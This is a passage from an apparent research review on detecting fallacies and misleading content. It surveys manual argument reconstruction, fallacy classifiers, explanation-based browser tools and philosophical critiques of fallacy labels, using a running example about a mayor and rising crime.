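The writer leaves all four questions open, but the argument fails most clearly on whether something else caused the rise, because the writer does nothing to rule out a regional trend. If crime also rose 11% in neighbouring cities, the mayor's policies would account for only about one percentage point of the increase. If crime stayed flat everywhere else, the argument would be much stronger, and the next step would be to check the policies themselves, since a budget that took effect in October, for example, can't have caused a rise in the spring.

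Until someone looks up those figures, the right verdict on the conclusion is "unsupported", not "false". The procedure also gives a fact-checking system something to search for that the 12% figure alone would not have suggested.

Musi and colleagues offer a shorter route, a key of 20 yes-or-no questions that stops at the first fault. The causal questions come near the end. If the two events might have coincided by chance, the fallacy is *post hoc*, and if they might have separate causes or a common one, it is false cause. The key is quick to teach, but the order of the questions affects the answer. An earlier question, on whether other data would have led to a different story, is meant to catch cherry picking. A reader who already knew the neighbouring cities' figures would stop there and label the mayor text as cherry picking. This may partly explain why causal fallacies were so rare in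 the researchers' counts. The key is also stricter than the account Demollin takes from Walton, in which an open question is a reason to investigate. Coincidence is nearly always possible, so a reader who applied the key literally would find a fallacy in almost any causal claim.

### Taking climate claims apart by hand

John Cook, who researches climate misinformation, developed the most systematic version of this procedure with two philosophers. *Deconstructing climate misinformation to identify reasoning errors* (Cook, Ellerton and Kinkead, 2018) sets out six steps. The analyst identifies the claim, writes out the argument for it as premises and a conclusion, and decides whether the conclusion is meant to be certain or only probable. The analyst then checks whether the conclusion follows, whether any word changes meaning within the argument, and whether the premises are true.

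The check on whether the conclusion follows does most of the work. If it doesn't follow, the analyst adds whatever hidden premise would make it follow. Take the familiar remark that the world's climate always changes. Zanartu, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation*, reconstruct it like this:

- Premise: climate has changed through natural causes in the past.
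- Premise: climate is changing now.
- Hidden premise: whatever caused climate change in the past must be causing it now.
- Conclusion: current climate change must be natural.

With the hidden premise included, the logic is fine, and the error is in that one sentence. You don't need to know any climate science to see that the premise is wrong. People died of natural causes long before there were cars, but that doesn't make today's road deaths natural. In ten of the twelve worked examples that Zanartu and colleagues give, the fallacy is in the hidden premise.

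Skeptical Science's *Deconstructing climate misinformation to identify reasoning errors* applies the method to the claim that 31,000 dissenting scientists show there is no expert consensus on climate change. The argument depends on the premise that people with science degrees are experts on climate change. Writing down that premise shows the need to check what the signatories' degrees are in, and almost none of them have expertise in climate.

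The philosopher Peter Ellerton writes in The Conversation's *How to use critical thinking to spot false climate claims* that all 42 common contrarian arguments the team analysed contained errors of reasoning that were independent of the science. This is the strongest form of the case for checking reasoning, because it means that a layperson could reject the arguments without settling any scientific dispute. It may be a little too strong, though, because the team chose arguments that scientists had already rebutted, and a determined analyst can usually find a hidden premise to object to. BaerbelW and Cook (2026), in *New Publication*, address the selection problem by describing a larger exercise, in which Ruby Flack, then an honours student at Monash University, analysed the claims in a comprehensive taxonomy of climate contrarianism. Someone would still have to apply the same method to good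 arguments about climate and see how many pass, to check that it doesn't find fault with almost any argument.

### FLICC and its classifier

Cook's group sorts the errors by a scheme called FLICC, which stands for fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry picking and conspiracy theories. All five are common in arguments against established science. Zanartu and colleagues used twelve more specific labels for their classifier and divided them into two types.

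Nine of the twelve fallacies are structural, so a reader can identify them from the form of the text. False choice has the form "P or Q; P; therefore not Q". An example is the claim that carbon dioxide can't drive temperature because temperature has driven carbon dioxide in the past, when each affects the other. The other three (misrepresentation, oversimplification and slothful induction, which means ignoring relevant evidence) require background knowledge. Someone who says that at the current rate of ice loss the sea would take a thousand years to rise 5 cm is assuming that the rate won't increase. A reader has to know that the rise is accelerating to see the problem.

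The researchers collected and labeled 2,509 examples of climate misinformation, using Cook's manual method to settle the difficult cases, and held back 256 for testing. They trained several small language models, and the best, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, reached a macro-F1 of 0.73. GPT-4 scored 0.30 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro 0.11, but both were given only a list of fallacy names, and far stronger models have since replaced them. Two earlier classifiers had scored 0.21 and 0.29 on their own climate texts, but that comparison is also loose because they used different sets of fallacies. Zanartu and colleagues found serious faults in the earlier datasets, including duplicates with conflicting labels and examples that appeared in both the training and test data.

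The scores only partly fit the distinction between the two types of fallacy. The average F1 is 0.76 for structural fallacies and 0.65 for those that need background knowledge. Slothful induction scored only 0.53 despite plenty of training examples, partly because it overlaps with cherry picking. But oversimplification, at 0.74, scored higher than false choice and false equivalence, which are supposedly visible in the text. Some scores are based on very few test examples, including the perfect score for fake experts (seven examples) and the 0.43 for false equivalence (eight).

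The division itself is also questionable. Cherry picking counts as structural, but one of the examples, "Sea ice is setting records this year", is misleading only because of a long-term decline that the text omits. Recognising the fake experts in the petition also takes outside knowledge. A model may learn that this petition usually carries that label, which works quite well for climate misinformation because people repeat the same arguments for decades. It would help much less with a new petition on another subject.

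Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the 0.73. First, every example in the data contains a fallacy and there is no label for "none", so the classifier assigns a fallacy to any climate text, including a good argument. Its score therefore measures only how well it names the fallacy in text already known to contain one. Second, the classifier doesn't break arguments into their parts. People did that for the hard cases when they chose the labels, and the model learned to predict the fallacy's name directly from the text.

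Naming the fallacy may not reveal much about how harmful a text is, either. *Testing the impact of fallacies and contrarian claims in climate change misinformation* reports an experiment in which 1,311 Americans saw invented Facebook posts that combined various contrarian claims with various fallacies. The content of the claim substantially affected their responses, but the type of fallacy did not. Posts that attacked climate solutions seemed the most credible to participants and divided them most along ideological lines. If these results hold up, a team should prioritize posts by subject and use the fallacy to work out what is wrong with them.

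### Labels without a reconstruction

Most early work on detecting bad arguments did not reconstruct them. In 2019 Da San Martino and colleagues published a corpus of 451 news articles in which professional annotators had marked the exact fragments that used any of 18 propaganda techniques. Some of the techniques were fallacies, such as the straw man and causal oversimplification, but others, such as loaded language and name-calling, were ways of wording things and needn't involve an argument. A detector had to find each fragment and name the technique.

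The LOGIC dataset of 2022 brought the same approach to textbook fallacies. It contains short examples of 13 types, mostly from quiz and teaching websites, with a separate set of climate texts as a harder test. Its creators argued that an argument's form matters more than its subject, and their model tried to ignore the content words and focus on the pattern. This suits classroom examples, which people write to make the pattern obvious. But the pattern alone doesn't distinguish the two climate arguments that Singh and colleagues contrast, since citing a climatologist and citing a talk-show host have the same form.

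Kamali, Romain and colleagues (2022), in *Using Persuasive Writing Strategies to Explain and Detect Health Misinformation*, show why labelling remains attractive. They labelled each of the 5,666 sentences in 242 health articles with any persuasive strategies it used, from a long list that included appeals to fear and the use of medical jargon to establish legitimacy. Their three annotators reached an average kappa of 0.88 on a sample of 25 articles, far higher than the agreement on fallacies in the COVID-19 studies. This is partly because the annotators were specialists who had helped develop the codebook, but it is also easier to judge whether a sentence appeals to fear than whether evidence is insufficient. The labels improved the accuracy of models that predicted whether an article was misinformation, and the method needs no outside evidence.

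In the mayor text, a detector of this kind might reasonably label the second sentence as causal oversimplification or the word "dangerous" as loaded language. The first label would show only that the causal claim is too simple, and the second would fit just as well if the mayor's policies really had doubled the murder rate. Neither would lead a reader to check the crime figures for neighbouring cities, because the assumption those figures would test is left unstated.

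## The case for telling readers why content misleads

A reader who sees the mayor text labeled "misleading" has very little basis for deciding whether to believe the label. Many researchers who build tools for readers therefore think that a warning should come with a reason. *VIGIL* (2026), a browser extension that looks for wording likely to trigger cognitive biases, is based on the view that readers benefit from knowing how a text affects their reasoning, as well as whether it is true.

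If a warning gives no reason, readers have to trust the detector. Even a detector that is usually right uses the same word for its correct warnings and its mistaken ones, so readers can't tell them apart.

A reason gives readers something to check. Suppose the warning beside the mayor text reads, "These figures cover one city, so they can't show that the mayor's policies caused the rise." Readers can look back at the text's two sentences and see that the writer mentions no other city.

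Explaining why content was flagged lets readers check the warning and reject it if it is wrong. For example, a detector might flag an argument that cites a climatologist and explain that the person cited is not an expert on climate. A reader who looks the person up will find that the warning is wrong. If the detector had given only a label, the same reader might have rejected a good argument.

Finally, knowing why one text misleads may help readers assess others. Someone who has noticed the missing comparison in the mayor text may look for one when a minister takes credit for a fall in unemployment.

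Any of these steps can fail. Readers may not check the reason, or may not know enough to do so. The stated reason also may not be what produced the verdict, since a language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. Explanations could do harm if they make wrong answers more convincing, a possibility that some experiments have tested with deliberately wrong verdicts.

### Trust in the text, trust in the tool

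Supporters of explanations want to reduce unwarranted trust in both the misleading text and the tool, but a single explanation can reduce one and increase the other. A clear paragraph about missing comparisons will probably make people doubt the text about the mayor. It may also make them trust the tool simply because the paragraph is well written, much as a polished interface can. So a study in which readers became more sceptical of texts gives little evidence about whether they trust the tool the right amount. To test that, researchers have to include some wrong warnings and record whether readers notice.

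### Five ways to explain the same mistake

Tools differ a lot in what they show the reader. The examples below are invented, and the first reuses the hypothetical 11% figure from the previous section.

| Kind of explanation | Example for the mayor text | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted evidence | "Crime also rose 11% in the neighbouring cities that year", with a link to the figures | Whether the source gives that number |
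| Named fallacy with its reason | "This may be *post hoc* reasoning. The rise followed the election, but the writer gives no sign that the policies caused it." | Whether the writer offers any other support |
| Diagram of the argument | A box for the 12% figure, an arrow to a box for the conclusion, and a dotted box on the arrow for the assumption that nothing else caused the rise | Whether the boxes match the text |
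| Repaired argument | "Crime rose 12% in the year after the new mayor took office. Whether the mayor's policies contributed is not yet clear." | Whether the new version is fair to the writer |
| Question | "Did crime rise in neighbouring cities too?" | The answer, which the reader has to find |

Only quoted evidence could show that the writer was right. If crime had stayed flat everywhere else, a tool that looked up the figures would find them, while a tool that named the fallacy or drew the diagram from the text alone would produce the same output whatever the figures were. A question can be irrelevant but not false, so it gives readers less to trust wrongly, but it leaves them to do all the work. A repaired argument is the easiest to absorb, but it attributes to the writer things they didn't say, and a reader who sees only the new version won't know what changed.

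### Naming the fallacy beside the sentence

*Think Fast, Think Slow, Think Critical* (Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes ClarifAI, an early tool of this type that used language models. The tool, designed at the University of Zurich, found propaganda techniques in news articles and explained them with some background. The paper's title refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and the designers hoped that explanations would prompt slow thinking. They report that the tool encouraged more critical reading in an online experiment, which measured this by readers' own accounts of how they had thought. A later experiment by the same group, described below, reused these measures.

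*Skeptik* applies the idea to nine fallacies, including *post hoc* and false cause. The extension underlines suspect sentences in a news article and draws a coloured line from each to a tag with the fallacy's name. Clicking the tag opens an explanation in three layers: why the passage may mislead, further evidence, and preparation for similar tricks the reader may meet later. Readers can also chat with the language model about the flag. The developers at Arizona State University word the flags tentatively ("This may be an example of...") because they expect some to be wrong.

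The developers had no collection of articles with the fallacies already marked, so they tested the detector indirectly, on 3,825 articles that the American company Ad Fontes Media had scored for reliability and political bias. Articles with more flagged fallacies per 1,000 words tended to be less reliable, with a correlation of −0.30, and more biased, with a correlation of 0.27. Statistical models built on the flags explained less than a quarter of the variation in either score. We would expect these results if the flags marked real fallacies, but also if the detector reacted to heated language, which is common in partisan writing. The developers acknowledge that they haven't shown that the flagged passages contain fallacies.

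Fifty Americans then worked through a demonstration and rated the tool from 1 to 5, taking about 24 minutes on average. They gave the annotations 4.21 and the explanations and corrections 4.00. Questions about the language model, including whether its findings seemed trustworthy, averaged 3.74. Five experts also tried the tool for half an hour each. One, who studies Chinese propaganda, noted that misinformation experts may not know much about climate change or the Iowa caucuses, the subjects of two of the test articles. These results are all opinions, and nobody measured whether people judged articles better with the extension or how they reacted to an incorrect flag.

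Some of the tool's flags look wrong. One of the developers' case studies is an Economist explainer on changes to the Iowa caucuses, the party meetings where members choose between presidential candidates. The article criticises the caucuses for being costly and poorly attended, then remarks that extreme cold can make things worse. The tool marked this remark as a hasty generalisation, on the grounds that the article neglects the benefits of caucuses. It also marked as a red herring a passage about the app whose failure delayed the results in 2020. The developers present both flags as correct, but cold weather can keep people at home, and a failure that delayed the results is relevant to an article about why the process is changing.

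The explanations in this case are fluent, and a hurried reader would probably accept them. But they also make the mistakes easy to find, because anyone who compares the reason with the sentence can see that they don't fit. An underline with no explanation would have been much harder to dispute.

The mayor text would expose another weakness. The developers mark *post hoc* and false cause as fallacies that need outside information, but the detection step works from the article and a set of definitions. They list fetching outside context as future work.

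### Asking questions instead

Another browser extension, *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025), gives no verdicts on truth. The researchers first had 12 students read some Reddit comments, then a short primer on judging arguments, then the same comments again. Many said they read more critically the second time, but they often found it tiring, and only three changed their stance, each by one point on a seven-point scale. The researchers concluded that software should do the tiring work of spotting suspect passages and leave the judgement to the reader.

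Their extension highlights passages that may contain one of five fallacies and explains each label on request. It suggests three web searches for each passage and summarizes the results. It also offers questions to think about and a place to discuss the passage with other users.

The builders showed users an accuracy figure of 84%, which came from testing Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model, on 531 textbook fallacies and 99 plain statements of scientific fact. They had already dropped two fallacies, hasty generalisation and red herring, because the model did poorly on them. When the model named a fallacy, it named the right one 84% of the time. The published counts imply that it flagged only four of the 99 scientific facts, but those facts aren't arguments, so they don't show how often it would flag a sound argument. Most of the test items were fallacies, which is unlikely to be true of an ordinary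 web page. The 84% is therefore a poor guide to how often a highlight on Reddit is right.

In the main study, 18 people each read two Reddit posts, one with the extension and one without. In each post, they picked the two most dubious passages and wrote a message about each one for future readers. On average, they started 4.06 searches with the extension and 2.89 without it, and looked at 6.32 results compared with 4.39. Both differences were statistically significant. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign of more critical reading.

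This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instructions told people to use the extension's features, and the searches the extension suggested counted towards the total. People also opened fewer links from search pages with the extension, an average of 1.11 compared with 2.61 without it. They opened another 0.50 from references in the extension's summaries. So they seem to have read more summaries and fewer sources. They were equally satisfied with their messages in both conditions, and the builders noticed no difference in how people wrote them.

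Few participants looked at the explanations of the fallacies. They said they had become familiar with the fallacies during the introduction, and some found the explanations too technical or too obvious. This weakens the case for explanation, because explanations can't help people reject wrong warnings if they don't read them. Participants preferred the searches and the questions. However, several said that the fallacies became easy to spot with repetition, and one expected to eventually stop needing the tool.

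Lim and colleagues report that their extension missed unsupported statements and that some of its questions were too generic to be useful. One participant worried that readers would look only at the highlighted parts and assume the rest was accurate, which would be another example of the implied truth effect. Three admitted to the "fallacy fallacy", dismissing a claim as false because it was argued badly. Lim and colleagues suggest showing highlights only after people have read the text, adding a short delay, and letting users vote to overturn a label.

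They also suggest that overreliance may be less of a problem here, because 13 of the 18 were sceptical when they saw the accuracy figure. But people who call themselves sceptical may still follow a tool's advice, and the study included no deliberately wrong highlights to test this. It measured behaviour, workload and opinions, but not whether anyone judged a passage correctly.

### Diagrams and repaired arguments

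DISPUTool is aimed mainly at researchers who study political communication, though its developers also want the public to use it. *DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025) contains transcripts of 44 televised US presidential debates from 1960 to 2020. Users can browse the claims, premises and fallacies that human annotators marked in them, or enter a debate text of their own. The tool labels the claims and premises in a new text and graphs which statements support or attack others. It then highlights any of six kinds of fallacy and offers a rewritten version without the fallacy.

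Of the tools here, this one has the most direct measurements of its detector, because the detector can be tested on the annotated debates. It reached an F1 of 0.79 for finding claims and premises, and macro-F1 scores of 0.69 for relations between statements and 0.74 for fallacies. Users who rely on the graph are relying on relation detection, the weakest of the three, and they cannot tell from the graph which arrows are wrong.

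The rewriting is the more unusual part. The developers wrote 747 repaired versions of fallacious passages and trained a language model on them, again Llama 3 8B. In one example, a candidate says that "there's been a lot of very divisive, dark things said about Muslims". The tool labels this an appeal to emotion and suggests "Numerous statements about Muslims have caused division and concern." The new sentence is calmer but isn't a better argument. If anything, it has a new problem, because the candidate described what people had said, while the rewrite makes a claim about the effects of those statements, which would need its own evidence.

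Many of the human-written repairs also delete or tone down text. One deletes a candidate's remark about risking a career for the future of America. All 747 examples concern emotional or patriotic appeals or appeals to popular opinion, and more than half are loaded language. None repairs a false cause, although the detector checks for that fallacy.

A model that had learned to tone down strong words might rewrite the second sentence of the mayor text as "The mayor's policies have reduced public safety." This removes the word "dangerous" but keeps the unsupported causal claim, which the tool would now present to the reader as sound. The argument needs a weaker conclusion. Goffredo and colleagues warn that their model may fail on fallacies outside its training set, that its output varies from one run to the next, and that the same argument can have several valid repairs.

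Seventeen volunteers each rated 15 rewritten arguments from several models. On a five-point scale, the rewrites scored 4.03 for staying on topic, 4.17 for being a suitable repair and 3.76 for cogency, meaning logical coherence and persuasiveness. Cogency scored lowest, although a repair is supposed to add it. The developers measured the detector's accuracy, but they collected only opinions on the rewrites and did not test whether seeing one helps people judge the original argument.

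### After the tool is gone

*Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (Hoferer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), the Zurich group's follow-up to ClarifAI, is the largest of these studies. The researchers divided 506 people recruited online into five groups. Three groups read a news article with a new version of the tool, in which GPT-4o highlighted any of 14 propaganda techniques. One of these groups also saw explanations of the techniques, another saw background information with sources, and the third saw both. All three then read a second article without help. A fourth group read an overview of the techniques before the second article, and a control group just read the second article. A week later, 424 of the participants returned and read a third article without help.

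While they had the tool, people reported more critical thinking than the control group did. The comparison is loose, because the tool groups were reading the first article and the control group the second, and because using the tool also made people spend more effort on the text. When everyone read the second article unaided, the difference vanished. After a week the groups were still much alike. (One of the ten comparisons between groups was statistically significant, which could easily happen by chance.)

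More worryingly, people who had used the tool felt more aware of propaganda but were no better than the others at judging whether particular statements were propaganda. Hoferer and colleagues conclude that readers used the tool as a "crutch". DIZH, the Zurich universities' digitalisation initiative, funded the work. Its summary, *Apollolytics*, reports that people with access to the tool were better able to identify propaganda, but the accuracy scores do not support this.

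Even this experiment doesn't test the central claim that a reason works better than a bare warning, because every group with highlights also got explanations or background information. One hint is that people who saw background information without explanations reported about as much critical thinking as people who saw explanations without background information.

Hoferer and colleagues blame the short exposure, the dry presentation and the use of paid participants, who may not have wanted to resist propaganda. They also warn that the tool's output could itself contain biases or misinformation. Zavolokina, Sprenkamp and colleagues accept in *Biased by design* (2025) that the models behind such tools have political biases. They recommend telling readers about these biases and giving them some choice over the tool's perspective.

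Some evidence suggests that readers can apply the lesson to new texts. Spinde, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Media Literacy*, trained people on texts labelled for media bias, then tested them on unlabelled articles about new topics. Unlike the Zurich group, they found an improvement in actual detection. The average person trained on human labels did better than about 66% of the control group, and the average person trained on AI labels did better than about 59% (50% would mean no effect). People learned most reliably from texts with the biased phrases marked. The mayor text, though, has no such phrase to mark, because it misleads by leaving something out.

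## The case against fallacy labels

Suppose the mayor in the example halved the city's night patrols in January. Crime had been flat for ten years and stayed flat in neighbouring cities, and nearly all the new crimes happened at night in the districts that lost patrols. The two sentences about the mayor would then be a fair summary of a strong case. A detector that read only those sentences would probably still label them *post hoc*, because the text has not changed.

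Sceptics about fallacy labels think that most names on the standard lists describe a pattern that good and bad arguments share, so readers who learn the name still don't know whether the argument is any good. Even a detector that applied every label exactly as its designers intended would have this problem.

### The fallacy fork

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, present the objection as a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. They argue that anyone who uses a fallacy label must define it either strictly or loosely, and that both choices fail.

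Strictly defined, *post hoc* is the error of concluding that A caused B merely because B came after A. People rarely make this error, since most know that one event can follow another by coincidence. Boudry and colleagues note that textbooks illustrate fallacies with invented examples and that real examples are hard to find.

Loosely defined, *post hoc* means concluding that A probably caused B, because B came soon after A and there is a plausible way for A to have caused it. This kind of reasoning is very common and often right. Boudry and colleagues compare someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a mushroom with someone who recovers from a cold three days after taking a homeopathic pill. Blaming the mushroom is sensible because some mushrooms are poisonous and poison causes nausea, but crediting the pill isn't, because homeopathic remedies are too dilute to have the claimed effect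 and colds clear up anyway. The mushroom is a less likely cause if the person gets airsick and is on a plane that has just taken off. The two inferences have the same form and differ only in the facts about mushrooms, pills or planes.

*Ad hominem* arguments, which attack the person behind an argument, work the same way. People who point out that a drug company paid for a study usually mean that we should treat it with caution, not that it must be wrong. Courts are similarly cautious about a witness who has a stake in the verdict. When the psychologist Daryl Bem published evidence for psychic powers, many sceptics were suspicious partly because he was known to be sympathetic to the paranormal. Other researchers then failed to reproduce the results and found major flaws in the methods.

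The same two sentences would be a bad argument in a second city where crime had been rising for years, neighbouring cities saw an 11% rise, and the mayor's only new policy concerned parking. The writer doesn't claim that the order of events proves anything, so they haven't made the strict error in either city. The loose definition fits the argument in both cities, so the label cannot distinguish the good argument from the bad one.

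For a reader in another country who knows nothing about the patrols or the neighbouring cities and has only the writer's single figure, "unsupported" is still the right verdict in both cities, even though the conclusion is true in one of them. But Boudry and colleagues point out that almost all good everyday arguments leave premises unstated. Someone who says it is bad to feed a cat vegetables because it isn't natural doesn't need to add that cats are carnivores. A detector that flagged every missing premise would flag nearly every argument. How much a writer can leave out depends on what the audience already knows, so the same two sentences might be acceptable in the city's own newspaper and misleading in a post that strangers share around the world.

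### What people do with the labels

In *Why Fallacies Don't Exist* (2026), Boudry recalls asking students to find fallacies in newspaper articles and political debates. The students began to see them everywhere and stopped engaging with what the arguments claimed, and most of the examples they found did not hold up on closer inspection. Boudry tried the same exercise and found almost no fallacies. Boudry's explanation is that people who have to find fallacies loosen their standards until they find some.

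This is one teacher's recollection, and a better course might have produced better students. But the exercise closely resembles giving a language model a news article and a list of fallacies to look for. Skeptik, for example, labelled a remark about cold weather in Iowa a hasty generalisation, as one of these students might have done.

People can also use the labels against good arguments. Boudry and colleagues describe climate deniers who dismiss the link between carbon emissions and warming as *post hoc* and the scientific consensus as an appeal to popularity. One prominent opponent of evolution accused its defenders of straw men and appeals to authority. The labels make this easy because they sound like established results of logic and seem to make further discussion unnecessary.

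Boudry reports that several critics of the fork have proposed the straw man and circular reasoning as counterexamples, since they consider them easy to define and common in real life. Boudry does accept that the prosecutor's fallacy is a serious and recurring error. A prosecutor commits it by confusing the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence.

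News stories can cause a similar confusion. Suppose that 90% of a town's 100,000 people are vaccinated, and that 90 vaccinated and 50 unvaccinated people are hospitalized. Most of the patients (64%) were vaccinated, but the risk of hospitalization was 1 in 1,000 for vaccinated people and 5 in 1,000 for unvaccinated people. Readers who conclude that the vaccine doesn't work have confused the share of patients who are vaccinated with the share of vaccinated people who become patients. This is a mistake in any context, so at least one fallacy has a strict definition and also occurs in real life.

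A reader who commented on Boudry's essay suggested treating fallacies as risk signals that call for a closer look. Boudry and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2015, which was to use the theory behind each fallacy to decide what to ask the speaker next, such as why someone's funding should matter in this case. However, they think the word "fallacy" hinders this because it turns a request for clarification into an accusation.

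### Measuring strength instead

The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, offer a replacement for the labels. They ask how much a reason should change someone's belief in the conclusion, and they answer with Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence. Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, give a convenient version that uses odds:

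odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. When the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change anyone's mind. Hahn and Hornikx give the example of someone trying to decide whether London is a tourist destination. Crowds with cameras are evidence that it is, but cars with four wheels are not, because every city has them.

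An argument from ignorance treats a lack of evidence against a claim as a reason to believe it. The textbook example is that ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't. "This drug is safe, because trials found no side effects" has the same form, but it can be a strong argument. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new drug causes a certain serious illness, and that if it does, it affects one patient in 1,000. Suppose also that nothing else causes the illness. The odds that the drug is safe start at 4 to 1.

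| Trial with no cases of the illness | Chance of this result if the drug is harmful | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the drug is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 patients | 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5% | about 20 | rises from 80% to 99% |
| 100 patients | 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% | about 1.1 | rises from 80% to 82% |

A news report could describe both trials in the same words, but the larger trial should nearly settle the matter, while the smaller one should barely change the reader's opinion because it would probably have missed the illness anyway. The argument about ghosts is also weak because we have no test that would reliably detect a ghost, and because ghosts were already unlikely to exist.

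The same method works for the mayor text. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the mayor's policies raised crime. The reader thinks a 12% rise had a 60% chance of happening if the policies raised crime and a 30% chance if they didn't. The ratio of these chances is 2, so the odds become 2 to 9, or 18%. If the reader then learns that crime stayed flat in the neighbouring cities, the 30% might fall to 5%. The ratio would then be 12, making the odds 12 to 9, or 57%.

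By this account, the 12% figure is weak evidence for the writer's conclusion, but it is still evidence. The argument is misleading because the writer states the conclusion as fact when the figure justifies only about 18% confidence in it. Yi measures this kind of gap between stated and justified confidence, which can be described without a fallacy label.

One objection is that the reader made up all of these numbers. Another reader could start at 50% and end at 67% given the same figure. Hahn and Hornikx reply that people may find it easier to judge a ratio than an absolute probability, and that a rational person should use real frequencies where they exist. They exist here, because the 30% depends on how often crime in similar cities changes by that much in a year. A detector would have to look up that frequency. A language model can easily produce a plausible percentage without doing so,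 and the decimal places might make the answer seem more authoritative than a fallacy label.

The theory is also incomplete, and Hahn and Oaksford claim only some success with a handful of the traditional fallacies. But Hahn and Hornikx report that ordinary people's judgements of argument strength in experiments often match the Bayesian predictions surprisingly well. If so, people may be better at judging how strong an argument is than at naming its faults.

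### Can there be a science of misleading content?

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, makes a related argument about misinformation research as a whole. In *Misinformation researchers are wrong* (2024), Williams argues that there can be no science of misleading content. This argument also takes the form of a dilemma. If researchers define misinformation narrowly, as clear falsehoods such as fabricated news, experts can identify it fairly reliably, but it is a small part of what most people read. If they define it broadly enough to include true content that misleads, it is very common, even in respected newspapers and experts' statements. But identifying it then requires someone to judge what the audience will infer, which omitted facts matter and what the truth is on disputed questions. Williams thinks that no scientific method settles these judgements, and that researchers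 bring their own biases to them.

Williams does not deny that true content can mislead, but argues that experts who sort content into "misleading" and "not misleading" are doing something closer to political commentary than to measurement, and shouldn't present the result as science.

The psychologists Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky, Sander van der Linden and colleagues have defended the field against this kind of criticism. *Liars know they are lying* (2024) argues that researchers can often identify deliberate deception, for instance by comparing a company's public statements with its internal documents, or people's public statements with their testimony under oath. *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2025) argues that misinformation is common enough to matter under any reasonably inclusive definition, and that it demonstrably affects what people believe and do. Van der Linden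 and others also hold that researchers can identify manipulation techniques, such as false dilemmas and scapegoating, without first determining whether a message is true.

The evidence about deliberate lies is strong, but it doesn't answer Williams, who is mainly concerned with content that contains no lie. The argument about how common misinformation is relies on the inclusive definitions that Williams thinks require contested judgements. The fallacy fork is a problem for the argument about techniques, because a choice between two options is a false dilemma only if a third exists, and the wording alone can't show whether one does.

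Even so, some of these judgements are more contested than others. Jennifer Allen and her co-authors used ordinary experiments to measure how vaccine headlines affected people's intentions. To call the headline about the doctor's death misleading, they also had to assume that the death was a poor reason to avoid the vaccine, and extensive safety data supported that assumption. The post about Trump, Biden and the Supplemental Poverty Measure is harder to judge, because people can reasonably disagree about which measure of poverty to use and how much of the change to attribute to the pandemic. A detector could be reliable on content like the vaccine headline but much less so on content like the poverty post.

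Scheme theorists have a different reply to both Williams and the fork. In their view, the critical questions supply the context missing from the pattern, because the answers are facts about the particular case. Those facts distinguish the city that lost its patrols from the city with the new parking rules. The questions also stay the same whichever party the mayor belongs to, which leaves less room for the bias that worries Williams, although whoever answers them could still be biased.

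Boudry and colleagues accept that context can do this, but they doubt that the label then adds anything. They call Walton's conclusion that *post hoc* consists of "leaping too quickly" to a cause somewhat lame, because it leaves almost all of the analysis still to be done. Hahn and Hornikx ask whether a critic must accept an argument that relies on an expert once its defender has answered all six of Walton's questions, or whether a seventh question might be relevant. It is also unclear what follows if the defender answers five and ignores the sixth.

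Hahn and Hornikx suggest combining the two approaches, using the scheme to supply the questions and Bayes' theorem to weigh the answers. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022) does this for expert opinion by building Walton's questions into a network of linked probabilities. Learning that an expert has a conflict of interest would then weaken the argument by some amount rather than make it pass or fail. This seems the most sensible outcome of the dispute. The sceptics and the scheme theorists would recommend nearly the same procedure and disagree mainly about whether to use the word "fallacy" in the final verdict.

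### How far experts agree

Studies suggest that trained annotators, the people who label texts for datasets, often choose different fallacy labels for the same text when they work separately. This is a reason to doubt that the labels describe something definite.

Experts can still disagree about fallacy labels after discussing them, as they did in FAINA, a dataset of 1,440 popular Italian tweets about migration, climate change and public health. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes how two experts separately marked the passages that used any of 20 fallacies and then met to compare their labels, repeating this for five rounds. The meetings were meant to correct slips, such as lapses of attention, while preserving differences in how the experts read the text. The dataset therefore contains two complete sets of labels, and its creators treat both as correct.

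In one example, a tweet cites an "American study" that found a mutation spreading four times faster. Both experts marked the phrase as vague and as an appeal to authority. One added evading the burden of proof and hasty generalisation, while the other added doubt, which means casting suspicion on something. A sceptic would question even the labels they agreed on, since a short post has little room to name a study and the study may have been good.

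The two experts each marked about 5,500 passages, almost four per tweet and roughly one for every eleven words. This is partly because the list includes slogans, loaded language and name-calling, which are common on social media. Still, a tool that highlighted text at that rate would do little to help readers decide which posts to distrust.

Other datasets have the same problem. For CoCoLoFa, people were asked to write comments that committed a particular fallacy. According to Singh and colleagues, experts who examined 237 of the comments judged 12 of them, about 5%, to be "fallacy-like but valid". Even people trying to write a bad argument sometimes use the fallacy's pattern in a good one. MAFALDA, a 2024 benchmark, allows for different readings by accepting several correct answers for the same passage.

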